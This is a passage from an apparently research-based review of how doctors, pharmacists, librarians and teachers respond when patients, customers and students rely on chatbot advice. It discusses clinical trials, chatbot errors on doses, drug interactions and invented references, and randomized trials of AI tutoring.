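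This finding is weak evidence of what will happen as chatbots become more common. Patients had used the trial's chatbot before only 8.6% of the exposed doctors' visits, so those doctors had few chances to learn from it. A doctor who hears the same objection to the same antibiotic several times a week might start to prescribe it less to everyone.

The doctors noticed that more of their patients were using AI, although the researchers had not told them about the experiment. Exposed doctors guessed that 25% of their patients had used it, while unexposed doctors guessed 16%. The 9-point gap is close to the actual 8.6%, though both guesses may also include patients who had used other AI tools.

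One reason may be that patients told them. Of the patients with the link who said in a survey after the visit that they had used the chatbot, 80.6% said they had mentioned it to the doctor. That is far above the 52% implied by Phreesia's American survey and the 12% in the Polish one. The Sichuan hospital had sent patients the chatbot and urged them to use it, so they had less reason to fear disapproval. If that explains the difference, a clinic could raise disclosure just by telling patients that asking a chatbot is acceptable. But patients who answer surveys may also be more talkative with their doctors.

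The experience may have affected patients for longer than it affected doctors. Chen and colleagues looked at the same patients' visits from October to December 2025, months after the links had expired. Patients who once had access no longer received fewer prescriptions, but their visits were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test. The difference in testing is only marginally significant, and the researchers call it suggestive.

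### Less satisfied patients, better-prepared patients

In the survey, 83.3% of patients with the link said they were very satisfied with their visits, compared with about 86% of other patients, and 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90%. After adjustment for differences in patients and doctors, the gap in intention to follow advice was 4.1 percentage points. The gap in satisfaction could be due to chance.

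Only 13% of patients answered the survey, which limits what these figures can show. The response rate was 11% among patients with the link and 13.5% among the exposed doctors' other patients. If the patients who didn't respond mostly had nothing to complain about, the results would make the chatbot look worse than it was.

The hospital's records, which cover everyone, show no clear difference in how many patients bought their prescribed medicines or completed the tests the doctor ordered. Patients seem to have been less willing to say they would follow the doctor's advice, but no less likely to start following it. There are other possible explanations, though. Some patients may have bought a drug but not taken it. Others who doubted a medicine may have already persuaded the doctor not to prescribe it, so the remaining prescriptions were mostly ones patients were happy to accept.

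It isn't clear that lower compliance is bad. In *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022) used Swedish records to measure how often people followed 63 medication guidelines. People without a doctor in the family followed them 54.4% of the time. The rate was 3.8 percentage points lower among doctors and their close relatives, even though they could get expert advice whenever they wanted. The gap was wider where the medical case for a guideline was weaker, so these better-informed patients may have been choosing which advice to ignore. A chatbot may not help people choose as well as a doctor in the family does, since a relative who is a doctor knows the patient's circumstances and can be asked again.

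The Sichuan doctors had a better impression of the visits than the patients did. Of the exposed doctors, 24.8% said their patients described symptoms very clearly, compared with 19.4% of unexposed doctors, and 36.7% found communication very smooth, compared with 30.6%. But exposed doctors were less likely than unexposed doctors to think their patients were very compliant. Each gap amounts to only about six doctors, and most could be due to chance. The doctors were also describing a month of patients, few of whom had used the chatbot.

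The same conversation can go better for the doctor and worse for the patient. Chen and colleagues suggest that a patient who arrives with a clear account is easier to deal with, but may also expect more explanation than fits into a nine-minute visit. They also suggest that doctors may be less polite to patients who seem knowledgeable, as in the experiment with simulated patients. Of the chatbot users who answered the survey, 84% rated it very helpful.

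That contrast is a reason to be careful with studies that stop when the conversation with the chatbot ends. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two that led people through structured preparation for a visit. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app. People who used the structured versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. But they answered immediately after the conversation, so their answers don't show how the visit went. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

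### When the doctor receives the chatbot's report

A chatbot can also prepare the doctor. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested one called PreA at two hospitals in western China. It questioned patients for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report on the patient's phone before the visit, so the patient did not have to decide whether to mention the chatbot.

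The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist as usual. They analysed results for 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Visits averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone, 28.7% shorter than the 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. This gave doctors back about 76 seconds per visit, but they spent roughly 11 of those seconds on extra reading. Results were similar for patients who used PreA with staff help.

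Patients who used PreA also liked their visits more, the opposite of the result in Sichuan. They rated ease of communication 3.99 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.44 for patients who received usual care, and their satisfaction was higher by a similar amount. Doctors rated the reports 3.69 for value in coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the usual information.

In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a commentary on the trial, Basu (2026) gives reasons to be cautious about these ratings. Patients knew whether they had used PreA, and may have rated the visit more highly because of the novelty and attention. Doctors were comparing a full report with a slip that gave only the patient's age and sex, so almost any report would have seemed useful. Basu considers the shorter visits the most reliable of the main results, but points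 out that part of the work has moved to the patient. On average, patients spent three and a half minutes with PreA and a little over one minute less with the doctor.

The two trials also seem to disagree about whether a chatbot changes what doctors decide. In Sichuan it did. But Tao and colleagues found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between the notes doctors wrote for patients with and without PreA, which reassured them that doctors were not simply copying the AI.

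But the trials measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted prescriptions and tests, while Tao and colleagues looked for patterns in notes, many of which had sections missing. With nearly 700 patients in each group, a count of prescriptions and tests would have revealed anything close to the 27-point fall estimated for users in Sichuan, but an analysis of incomplete notes could have missed it. Basu argues more broadly that failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than watching which of the AI's suggestions doctors accept, change or reject. Tao and colleagues also did not check diagnoses against an independent standard or count repeat visits or harms, so it is unclear whether the shorter visits were as good for patients' health.

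Chatbot advice may compete with the doctor's when it goes to the patient and support the doctor's work when it goes to the doctor, but the trials differed in too many other ways to establish this. Everyone assigned to PreA had agreed to use it, whereas only about one in six patients with the Sichuan link did so. The chatbots, hospitals and surveys also differed. A better test would use the same chatbot throughout and randomly decide whether the patient, the doctor or both see its output. Neither trial taught doctors how to respond to a chatbot's advice, so they don't show what explicit guidance would add.

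Sending the report to the doctor solves the problem of disclosure, but a doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis before meeting the patient might stop looking for alternatives, and then nobody is checking the advice independently. *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (Chitla, Cui and Li, 2026) registers a field experiment in China that should help show how serious this problem is. The experiment compares usual care with two kinds of AI assistance, one of which adds a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan to the doctor's draft notes. The researchers plan to look for distortions in doctors' decisions.

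## How do pharmacists and librarians check what people bring from a chatbot?

Pharmacists and librarians often get narrower questions than doctors do. A customer might ask whether two medicines are safe together, or a student might ask for an article that ChatGPT recommended. The professional can check the chatbot's claim against a record, such as a drug label or a library catalogue, and the person rarely needs an appointment. Most of the evidence concerns chatbots' mistakes and the work of finding them, and little of it covers what happens after people hear the correction.

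### Changing a medicine after asking AI

SingleCare, a US prescription discount card company, surveyed 1,000 adults on 13 March 2026. It reports that 46% had asked AI about medicines and 49% had changed how they took a medicine because of AI. The changes included switching to an over-the-counter or natural alternative (25%), starting a medicine (23%), changing the dose (20%) and stopping a medicine (16%).

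The 49% is hard to interpret. SingleCare describes it as a share of AI users in one place and of respondents in another. It can hardly be a share of all respondents, because only 46% had asked AI about medicines at all. But the company's breakdown by age doesn't fit 49% either. Only adults under 25 exceed that figure, the share falls to 23% among people aged 75 and over, and the average would be somewhat under 40% in a sample with the age mix of the US population. SingleCare also has a commercial interest, and recommends its own service over AI for checking drug prices.

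*Public use of ChatGPT for medication information in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that a similar share, about a third of 475 adults, had changed how they used medicines. The researchers recruited through social media, so their sample probably overrepresents keen internet users. Neither survey shows how many of the changes did harm, since someone who moved a tablet to the evening to avoid nausea counts the same as someone who stopped taking a blood thinner.

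In the SingleCare survey, 33% of people said they checked AI's information with a healthcare provider, 35% verified its sources, and 32% did nothing to check it. The 33% is close to the earlier rough estimate that about 30% of chatbot advice on physical health reaches a professional. But SingleCare doesn't say how many of these providers were pharmacists, or whether people checked before they changed anything.

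Chad Shaffer, a doctor quoted by SingleCare, had a patient who stopped taking the diabetes drug metformin after asking AI about side effects, though she hadn't had any. She agreed to resume it after he explained that the risk was fairly low and the benefit larger. A pharmacist might have found out sooner, because a pharmacy has a record of when a patient stops collecting a drug, even if she never mentions the chatbot.

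Pharmacists in Spain say people ask them about illnesses that ChatGPT has "diagnosed", according to Redacción Médica's *Farmacéuticos alertan sobre ChatGPT* (2026). The pharmacists worry about delayed diagnoses, medication errors and drug interactions. A pharmacist can't confirm the illness by checking a drug label, so the main way they can help may be to send the person to a doctor.

### How well do chatbots handle doses?

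Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, gave eight AI models 230 questions, most of them from Reddit, about paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) and ibuprofen. Two people marked each question "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" using the limits on US drug labels, and agreed on 222 of the 230.

One Reddit user asked about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. GPT-4o-mini's answer approved this because the total was 4,000 mg, the general daily maximum, but it did not account for the 1,000 mg limit on a single dose. A pharmacist could catch the mistake by reading the packet. The packet might also show that the daily total is too high, since Extra Strength Tylenol, a common US brand, has a daily limit of 3,000 mg.

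| Model | Correct answers | Prohibited doses approved | Permitted doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 89.2% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 87.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 77.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 51.4% | 78.6% |

*Four of the eight models. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 49.6%.*

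GPT-5.6-terra approved far fewer prohibited doses than GPT-4o-mini, but it also approved only about half of the permitted ones. Someone who followed its advice would be less likely to take too much, but more likely to put up with a headache unnecessarily. A pharmacist correcting GPT-4o-mini's advice would mostly be telling people not to take another tablet, but with GPT-5.6-terra would often be telling them that they could.

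When Kousar and colleagues gave the models the label information, accuracy rose, but the models became more likely to overlook missing information in a question. This is a serious weakness because 42 of the questions lacked a necessary detail, such as the time of the last dose, or needed clinical judgement. Both a pharmacist and a chatbot can ask when the customer took the last tablet, but the test required the models to answer immediately, so it may make chatbots look worse than they are in a longer conversation. Five of the eight models were also fairly small and available for anyone to download, and stronger models than any of the eight have appeared since.

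### Missed interactions and false alarms

Checking for interactions means comparing each medicine a person takes with every other. Eight medicines make 28 pairs, so a chatbot has many chances to raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 the medicine lists of 101 intensive-care patients in Turkey and asked it to report only serious interactions. It produced 726 alerts. The interaction checker in UpToDate, a reference service that hospitals subscribe to, rated only 80 (11%) as serious enough to consider changing the treatment, and listed no interaction for 349. ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate put in its second most serious category.

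Some of the paper's figures for patients conflict. It reports that UpToDate found a serious interaction in 84 of the 101 patients, but also that the median number of interactions per patient was zero, which would mean at least half had none. The alert counts are probably more reliable. UpToDate can also miss interactions, and Ceylan and colleagues treat it as a point of comparison rather than as the correct answer.

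*ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety* reports a much better result. The free version of GPT-5 identified 95% of the drug interactions in 40 invented surgical cases. But the example cases list only two or three medicines each, compared with an average of about eight in intensive care, and the 95% figure doesn't account for false alarms.

False alarms about drug combinations can do harm outside hospital, where a worried person may stop taking a medicine they need. Pharmacists may therefore do as much good by telling people that a combination is safe as by warning them about a dangerous one.

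Harder cases also seem to produce worse answers. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026), Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche asked four chatbots whether 100 older patients needed different doses because of their kidney function. The answers tended to be worse for patients with weaker kidneys, and one chatbot's were also clearly worse for patients on more medicines. The correlations were modest. The chatbots date from October 2024, but newer models still make some basic mistakes. *RxEval* (2026), a test of prescribing for hospital-style cases, includes examples in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlooked a recorded allergy or a medicine the patient was already taking.

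A pharmacist also has to look for what a chatbot left out. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Copilot and Gemini averaged 93% and 98% accuracy on patients' questions about cancer tablets, but their answers contained only 61–74% of the relevant information. A pharmacist who checked only whether each sentence was true would have approved most of these answers.

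Chatbots answer some common pharmacy questions better than others. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, which tested the three chatbots on questions in Thai, found them all weak on children's medicines, herbal products and identifying drugs, but ChatGPT answered every question on side effects correctly.

### Do pharmacists give better answers?

Pharmacists do better than chatbots in some of these tests, but pharmacists usually grade the answers. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) describes a comparison in which three pharmacists rated answers to 30 questions and scored every chatbot below the pharmacists. It also describes a test on doses of long-acting antipsychotic injections, in which OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians, was right 95% of the time and ChatGPT 40%. All the tools had the most trouble with what to do after a missed dose.

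In the New Zealand study *A real‐world analysis of AI chatbot performance for medicines information enquiries*, Yorkston, Borrie and Chin (2026) gave Copilot and Gemini 20 questions in early 2024 that a hospital medicines service had already answered. Only 6 of the 40 answers were complete enough to act on safely, though none carried a high risk of harm. Twelve of the 40 also led the experts to review the service's own answer, which Yorkston and colleagues note may have improved it. A pharmacist who dismissed every incomplete answer would have missed these reasons to recheck the service's advice.

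### Checking one interaction, step by step

Pharmacists at Long Island University asked an early version of ChatGPT whether Paxlovid, an antiviral for COVID-19, interacts with verapamil, a medicine that lowers blood pressure. According to Fox Business' *Study finds ChatGPT provided inaccurate answers to medication questions*, it answered that no interactions had been reported. A customer might bring that answer to the pharmacy along with a new prescription for Paxlovid.

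The pharmacist starts with the ingredients. Paxlovid contains nirmatrelvir and ritonavir, and ritonavir slows the breakdown of nirmatrelvir by blocking a liver enzyme called CYP3A4. The same enzyme breaks down verapamil, so taking verapamil with Paxlovid can cause verapamil to build up in the customer's blood and lower their blood pressure too far.

The pharmacist then looks up Paxlovid and verapamil in an interaction checker or on the Paxlovid label. The US label lists verapamil among the drugs that call for caution, monitoring and perhaps a lower dose. So the chatbot was wrong, but the customer may still be able to take Paxlovid.

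The right advice depends on details that the chatbot may never have received. The pharmacist asks about the customer's verapamil dose, usual blood pressure, kidney function, other medicines and any dizziness. The pharmacist may then call the prescriber to agree on closer monitoring, a temporary change in the verapamil, or a different antiviral. The decision is urgent because patients should start Paxlovid within five days of the first symptoms.

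A current chatbot would probably get this pair right, since GPT-5 did well on short lists of medicines. But the same procedure works for less familiar pairs, and it shows why the pharmacist needs information from the customer as well as from the database.

### What pharmacists know about chatbots

Surveys of pharmacists mostly cover people who work in hospitals. *Assessing Pharmacists' Use and Perception of AI Chatbots in Pharmacy Practice* (Li, Sheehan and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 194 American pharmacists who supervise students, out of 1,877 invited. Of those who replied, 30% had ever used a chatbot, and 75% said they were unlikely to base a recommendation about a patient's care on one. Of the 29 who worked in community pharmacies, 4 had used one. These answers date from early 2024, so many more pharmacists have probably tried a chatbot by now.

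The Royal College of Pharmacy in Britain surveyed 141 pharmacists in March 2026. It found that 64% had used AI at work, 49% felt positive about it, and 74% had some concerns, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Nearly three-quarters of pharmacists concerned about use of AI in practice*. But the respondents chose to take part, and only three worked in community pharmacy, where the public is most likely to walk in with a question. Sushma (2026) surveyed community pharmacists for *Adoption of ChatGPT as a Drug Information Resource*. In that survey, 55% felt more confident advising patients when they used ChatGPT, though this isn't evidence that they gave better advice, and 32% worried about its reliability and missing sources.

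A pharmacist can check a dose without ever having used a chatbot. Experience with chatbots would help more with finding out how the customer got the answer, such as whether they left out some of their medicines when they asked.

Guidance for pharmacists focuses on the AI they use themselves. In *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in pharmacy* (2026), the General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates the profession in Great Britain, says it expects pharmacists to review AI outputs for accuracy and bias, tell patients how AI contributes to their care, and remain personally accountable for their decisions. The statement doesn't cover customers who arrive with a chatbot's advice.

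The Pharmacists' Defence Association (PDA), a British membership body, published its own AI guidance in August 2026. It calls its approach "Professional-in-the-Loop", in which the pharmacist keeps active oversight of any decision AI may influence (PDA, 2026). According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *PDA becomes latest pharmacy body to publish AI guidance*, pharmacists should critically evaluate AI outputs before acting on them. Pharmacists could apply the same rule to a customer's chatbot answer, but it doesn't cover how to persuade the customer.

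The scoping review *artificial intelligence for medicines information* (2026) concludes that pharmacists have a critical role in evaluating medicines information from AI, but their involvement "remains ill-defined". The Royal College says AI's effects on patient communication, safety and outcomes need more study. None of these surveys and tests measured whether a pharmacist's correction changed what a customer took or left the customer better off.

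### How a chatbot invents a reference

The Long Island pharmacists also found that ChatGPT cited references that didn't exist to support its answers. Librarians have been dealing with such references since shortly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. References follow a fixed pattern of author, title, journal, volume and page numbers, so a model can easily fill each place with something likely, such as a scholar who works on the subject or a journal that publishes on it. But predicting likely text doesn't involve checking that the parts belong to one real article.

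AskAway's *How to Handle AI Generated References*, written for librarians who answer questions on a Canadian online chat service, gives the example of a student who wanted "The African American Dream: A Conceptual Framework" by Nikitah Okembe-RA Imani, supposedly in a 2009 issue of the *Journal of African American Studies*. The article doesn't exist, but the author, journal, volume and issue numbers are real. A student who checked only the author or the journal would have had good reason to think the article was real too.

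The International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs large archives, has warned researchers about invented records. Paul, in *Librarians can't keep up with bad AI*, quotes its explanation that AI tools "cannot indicate that no information exists". That is too broad a claim about current chatbots, since many can search the web and report that they found nothing. It is more accurate when a chatbot answers without searching, but the user may not notice whether it has searched.

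In *What is an AI hallucination?*, an answer for students at San Diego State University, Maguire says there is no evidence that asking better questions solves the problem of hallucination. A more detailed request may even produce a more convincing invention, since it gives the model more to match. Looking up the item the chatbot provided is more reliable.

### Why it takes so long to prove that something doesn't exist

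In 2023 Rebecca Schneider, then a reference librarian at the Library of Virginia, described one of these searches. A researcher had asked for a journal article from the 1970s. Schneider's colleague Dave Grabarek looked in the print and digital versions of the journal and in online indexes. Schneider repeated his search, then tried JSTOR, a database of academic articles, and WorldCat, a worldwide library catalogue. She read the endnotes of the author's other books while Grabarek went through printed bibliographies.

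They had good reason to keep looking. Librarians are used to requests with a misspelt name or the wrong year, but this reference didn't look garbled. The journal issue matched its date, and the author was a well-known legal historian.

Schneider finally went back to the only place that cited the article, a 300-word history piece on a news website. She noticed repetitive wording and a last paragraph that didn't connect to the rest, and recognised the style of ChatGPT. Two of the piece's three sources were fictional. She then asked ChatGPT for an article about the singer Ella Fitzgerald with scholarly citations. Two of the four sources it listed were invented, one had the wrong publisher, and one credited a children's book to the wrong author.

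A librarian who finds an article can stop searching, but each failed search leaves open the possibility that the article is somewhere else. A failed search is weaker evidence when the catalogue is incomplete. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the puzzling requests are for real items, and that one search finds a real item 90% of the time. After one failed search, the chance that the item exists falls from 50% to about 9%. Now suppose the request is for a letter in a partly catalogued archive, where a search would find a real letter only 30% of the time. After one failed search, there is still a 41% chance that the letter exists, and it takes seven independent failed searches to bring that chance below 9%.

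Sarah Falls, who is in charge of researcher engagement at the Library of Virginia, says in Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist" than to deal with an invented published work. Her library estimates that ChatGPT generates about 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. This is one official's estimate for one library, and only some of those questions contain false references. In WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026), librarians also report more requests for invented items, but they give no count that would show whether Virginia is typical.

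### What librarians say to the person who asked

Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* describes patrons who insist that a title invented by a chatbot is real and accuse librarians of hiding it. These patrons seem to trust the chatbot over the librarian about what the library holds, even though the librarian can search the catalogue in front of them. The accounts don't show how common this is, and the news is less likely to cover patrons who accept the librarian's answer.

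To save time, AskAway's procedure has the librarian check in an ordinary search engine whether the reference exists before looking for a copy in library systems. If it exists, the librarian shows the student how to get it. If it doesn't, the librarian acknowledges that the reference looked ideal for the student's project, then offers better search terms and suitable databases. The student came for material on a subject, so a real article on the same subject may be just as good.

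AskAway also advises librarians not to ask directly whether a reference came from ChatGPT, because the student may become defensive, and suggests asking how they found it instead. Doctors, by contrast, are advised to ask patients about AI routinely and openly. The difference may be sensible, since a student could be admitting to something a teacher has forbidden. But librarians don't all agree on this approach. The Library of Virginia plans to ask people to check their sources first and to disclose any that came from AI.

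Asking people about AI won't help when they don't know it was involved. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that requests for invented books increased after American newspapers printed a summer reading list that a freelancer had produced with AI. Academic journals can mislead people in the same way. In Retraction Watch's *librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026), a hospital librarian in Sheffield, England, describes looking for a published paper's sources for a psychologist and finding that many didn't exist. A student who copied references from that paper could cite fake sources without ever using a chatbot.

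Librarians also try to teach people to check for themselves. Schneider recommends lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it. The Red Cross advises researchers to start from its online catalogue or from references in published scholarship, though the Sheffield case shows that published references aren't always reliable. These accounts describe methods but don't show whether students who have had a lesson, or a polite correction on AskAway, go on to check their next reference. A test would need to mix real references with invented ones, because a student who had learned to distrust everything would catch all the invented ones but also reject the real ones.

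### A label, a catalogue and the limits of each

Librarians can usually be more certain than pharmacists, because anyone can open a journal issue and see whether a particular article is in it. A pharmacist can be equally sure that 2,000 mg of paracetamol is over the label's limit for one dose. But whether a particular person should take verapamil with Paxlovid depends on that person, and the intensive-care study shows how much people can disagree about which interactions matter.

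The librarian's check also establishes less than the pharmacist's. A real article may not support what the chatbot said about it, so someone still has to read it. A student who asks only for a copy could leave with a genuine source for a false claim.

Librarians probably hear about a larger share of chatbot mistakes than pharmacists do, though the evidence here doesn't support a number for either share. Someone who wants to read an article that a chatbot invented won't be able to find it, so they have a reason to ask a librarian for help. A student who only pastes the reference into an essay has no such reason. Wrong advice about medicines can also go unchecked, because people can follow it using tablets they already have at home.

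Pharmacists and librarians can also reject something that is right. A pharmacist might warn a customer off a safe combination, and a librarian might dismiss a real book as an invention. Schneider once had a request for "Chicago in Black and White" and realised that the patron wanted Erik Larson's *The Devil in the White City*. A librarian who had spent the morning searching for invented titles might have given up after the first empty search. The more requests are for invented items, the more reasonable it becomes to give up early. The Library of Virginia expects to limit the time its staff spend verifying information, which may make it harder for people to find obscure records that do exist.

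## Do teachers change how students rely on AI, and what they learn?

Relying on a chatbot can harm students even when its answers are correct, because they may copy an answer without learning anything. The harm may only show later, when they have to work without the chatbot. Teachers face this problem more than doctors and pharmacists do, because a patient who follows correct advice about a medicine gets what she needs.

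*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes an experiment in a course on mathematical proof, in which 75 randomly chosen students got access to AI support earlier than 78 others. While only the early group had access, it scored about 2.6 points higher on homework, after adjustment for earlier homework. On a midterm exam without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a gap small enough to be due to chance. An instructor who saw only the homework would have thought the AI was helping students learn.

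Teachers can guide students' use of AI at several points. Before students ask anything, the teacher can choose the tool, such as a chatbot that gives hints but not the answer, and decide when students may use it, such as only after they have tried the problem. During a lesson, the teacher can write the opening question and pause the class to discuss the replies. Afterwards, the teacher can check a student's reasoning by asking for an explanation of one step. However, students do most homework when the teacher isn't there to see it.

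### How many students get guidance?

*More Students Use AI for Homework*, a RAND report by Schwartz and Diliberti (2026), found that the share of American students from middle school to college using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). Most students surveyed did not think that using AI for schoolwork was cheating in general, but using it to get homework answers was an exception, MeriTalk SLG reports. Older students were more likely to say that the rules differed from teacher to teacher.

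Many schools have no AI rules for teachers to apply. In RAND's 2025 surveys, 45% of principals reported policies on AI, and 34% of teachers reported policies on AI and academic integrity, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, surveyed 806 teachers for *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025). MeriTalk SLG reports that 46% of them said AI was generally permitted in the 2024–25 school year, up from 36% a year earlier.

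Teachers get little help with their own use of AI either. *Teaching for Tomorrow*, a 2026 survey of 2,069 public-school teachers by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, covered ten tasks that teachers might use AI for. Of the teachers surveyed, 34% had no guidance from administrators on any of these tasks, and 48% had only informal guidance. That leaves fewer than one in five with a written policy or other official guidance.

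Educators and students disagree about how much students are taught about AI. Education Week (2026) surveyed 499 teachers, principals and district leaders, and nearly eight in ten said high school students in their district were getting lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly. But Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* reports that only 27% of 1,017 teenagers surveyed in spring 2026 said a teacher had ever talked with them about AI. Both findings could be true, because a district can offer lessons that most of its students never take. The surveys also asked different questions, and Common Sense Media has published two versions of its question, one about how AI works and the other about using it safely. Still, the gap resembles the one between doctors who say they discuss chatbot advice and patients who don't remember the discussion.

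### What students do with the answers

Surveys of students give the most direct, though self-reported, evidence of copying. Common Sense Media found that 70% of teenagers used AI for schoolwork and that 63% of those users got answers from it, or about 44% of all teenagers. A quarter of users handed in the answer as it was, 31% rewrote it to sound like themselves, and 35% improved it with what they knew. These groups overlap, and some students probably didn't admit to copying.

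Only the last of these habits requires much thought about the subject. Rewriting an answer may do more to hide the copying from a teacher than to help the student understand the answer. The published figures don't show how many copied answers were wrong, so they measure reliance but not over-reliance in the sense of following wrong advice.

### A chatbot that answers and a chatbot that hints

A teacher's choice of AI tool can greatly affect what students learn. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with high school mathematics students in Turkey. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it (17% worse, according to Machine Herald, 2026). A second group, whose version was restricted to tutoring-style guidance, avoided this harm. The experiment lasted only four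 90-minute sessions, so it doesn't show the effects of using either version for a year.

This was mainly a test of the software. A teacher could presumably have protected the class by choosing the restricted version, but only if students didn't use the unrestricted one at home.

In the World Bank's trial in Nigeria (De Simone and colleagues, 2025), teachers supervised students' use of AI. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) includes it among the trials in which AI improved learning under guided interaction. But the trial tested the chatbot and the supervision together, so it can't separate their effects. Most of the larger trials since then have the same limitation.

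Four of these trials appeared in 2026. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the Sierra Leone trial that Ghahramani (2026) announced in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. Oreopoulos and Low studied schools in Tennessee. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the University of Maryland, and *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports one at mostly American universities.

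| Trial | Who took part | What the comparison group had | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Teaching with Gemini* | 1,763 students in 12 schools, for eight weeks | Usual mathematics lessons | +0.26 on a mathematics test |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Students in remedial mathematics at 18 middle schools, over two years | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a mathematics test |
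| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 students and 30 instructors, for one term | The same or similar courses without the AI tutor | −0.37 on final grades within the same course; −0.29 across all courses |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students in 55 classes, over three semesters | Similar classes that started using AI a term later | +0.32 on exams without AI, or +0.26 if each class counts equally |

For comparison, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts the average effect of AI access in 14 other studies at 0.19 standard deviations. In its own experiment, AI also raised test scores, but the gain faded.

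### Lessons led by a teacher, and a tutor one click away

In Sierra Leone, teachers built lessons around Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that mostly asks students questions. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked on it with Gemini, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up. Teachers also wrote opening prompts for students to use. They ran these lessons for half of the week's mathematics periods, and 69% of students reached the intended 12 hours.

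In the chat records, students mainly wanted a direct answer in 5% of conversations, and Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2.1% of its messages. These low rates are encouraging, but the software, the teacher's prompts and the presence of a partner could each have discouraged copying. The records also don't show what the same students would do alone with an ordinary chatbot.

The size of the gain deserves some caution. Google ran the trial of its own product, although an outside company wrote and administered the tests. Given the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress, but that conversion implies that students in comparable countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. Stronger students gained more. The published estimates imply a gain of about 0.06 standard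 deviations for a student who began one standard deviation below average, and 0.45 for a student who began one standard deviation above.

The Tennessee students also had an adult with them, in daily sessions of four to eight students. They practised on Khan Academy, an online learning site, and could message its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Khanmigo doesn't give answers, and most students made little use of it. Although 96% messaged it at least once, the median student sent it nothing on two thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

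In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself, but students didn't send noticeably more messages. "The issue is that most students don't use it that way," Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, meaning as a good tutor. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains in mathematics were about what Khan Academy would have produced without AI and probably came from the extra practice.

AI may well work when a teacher leads the lesson and do little when a student has to seek it out, but the two trials also differed in country, software, students and the teaching the comparison group received. Many of the comparison students in Tennessee already had practice software of their own, so the program had less to add.

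Teachers can at least affect how much students use a tool. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an Arizona district where teachers assigned problems on Goblins, a practice site with an AI tutor. About half of 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less. Students who practise more may be keener, so this comparison doesn't show that Goblins helped them. Two problems a week is also not much, and only 6% of students used the site for at least half an hour a week.

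### Instructors who could set up the AI themselves

The Maryland tutor gave instructors two of the powers described earlier. They chose which course materials it drew on, and they could switch it from answering directly to guiding students towards an answer. Few switched it, and Bartanen (2026) notes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only two instructors ended the term with the guiding mode on. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about guided tutoring, but it suggests that many instructors will leave a chatbot on its default setting.

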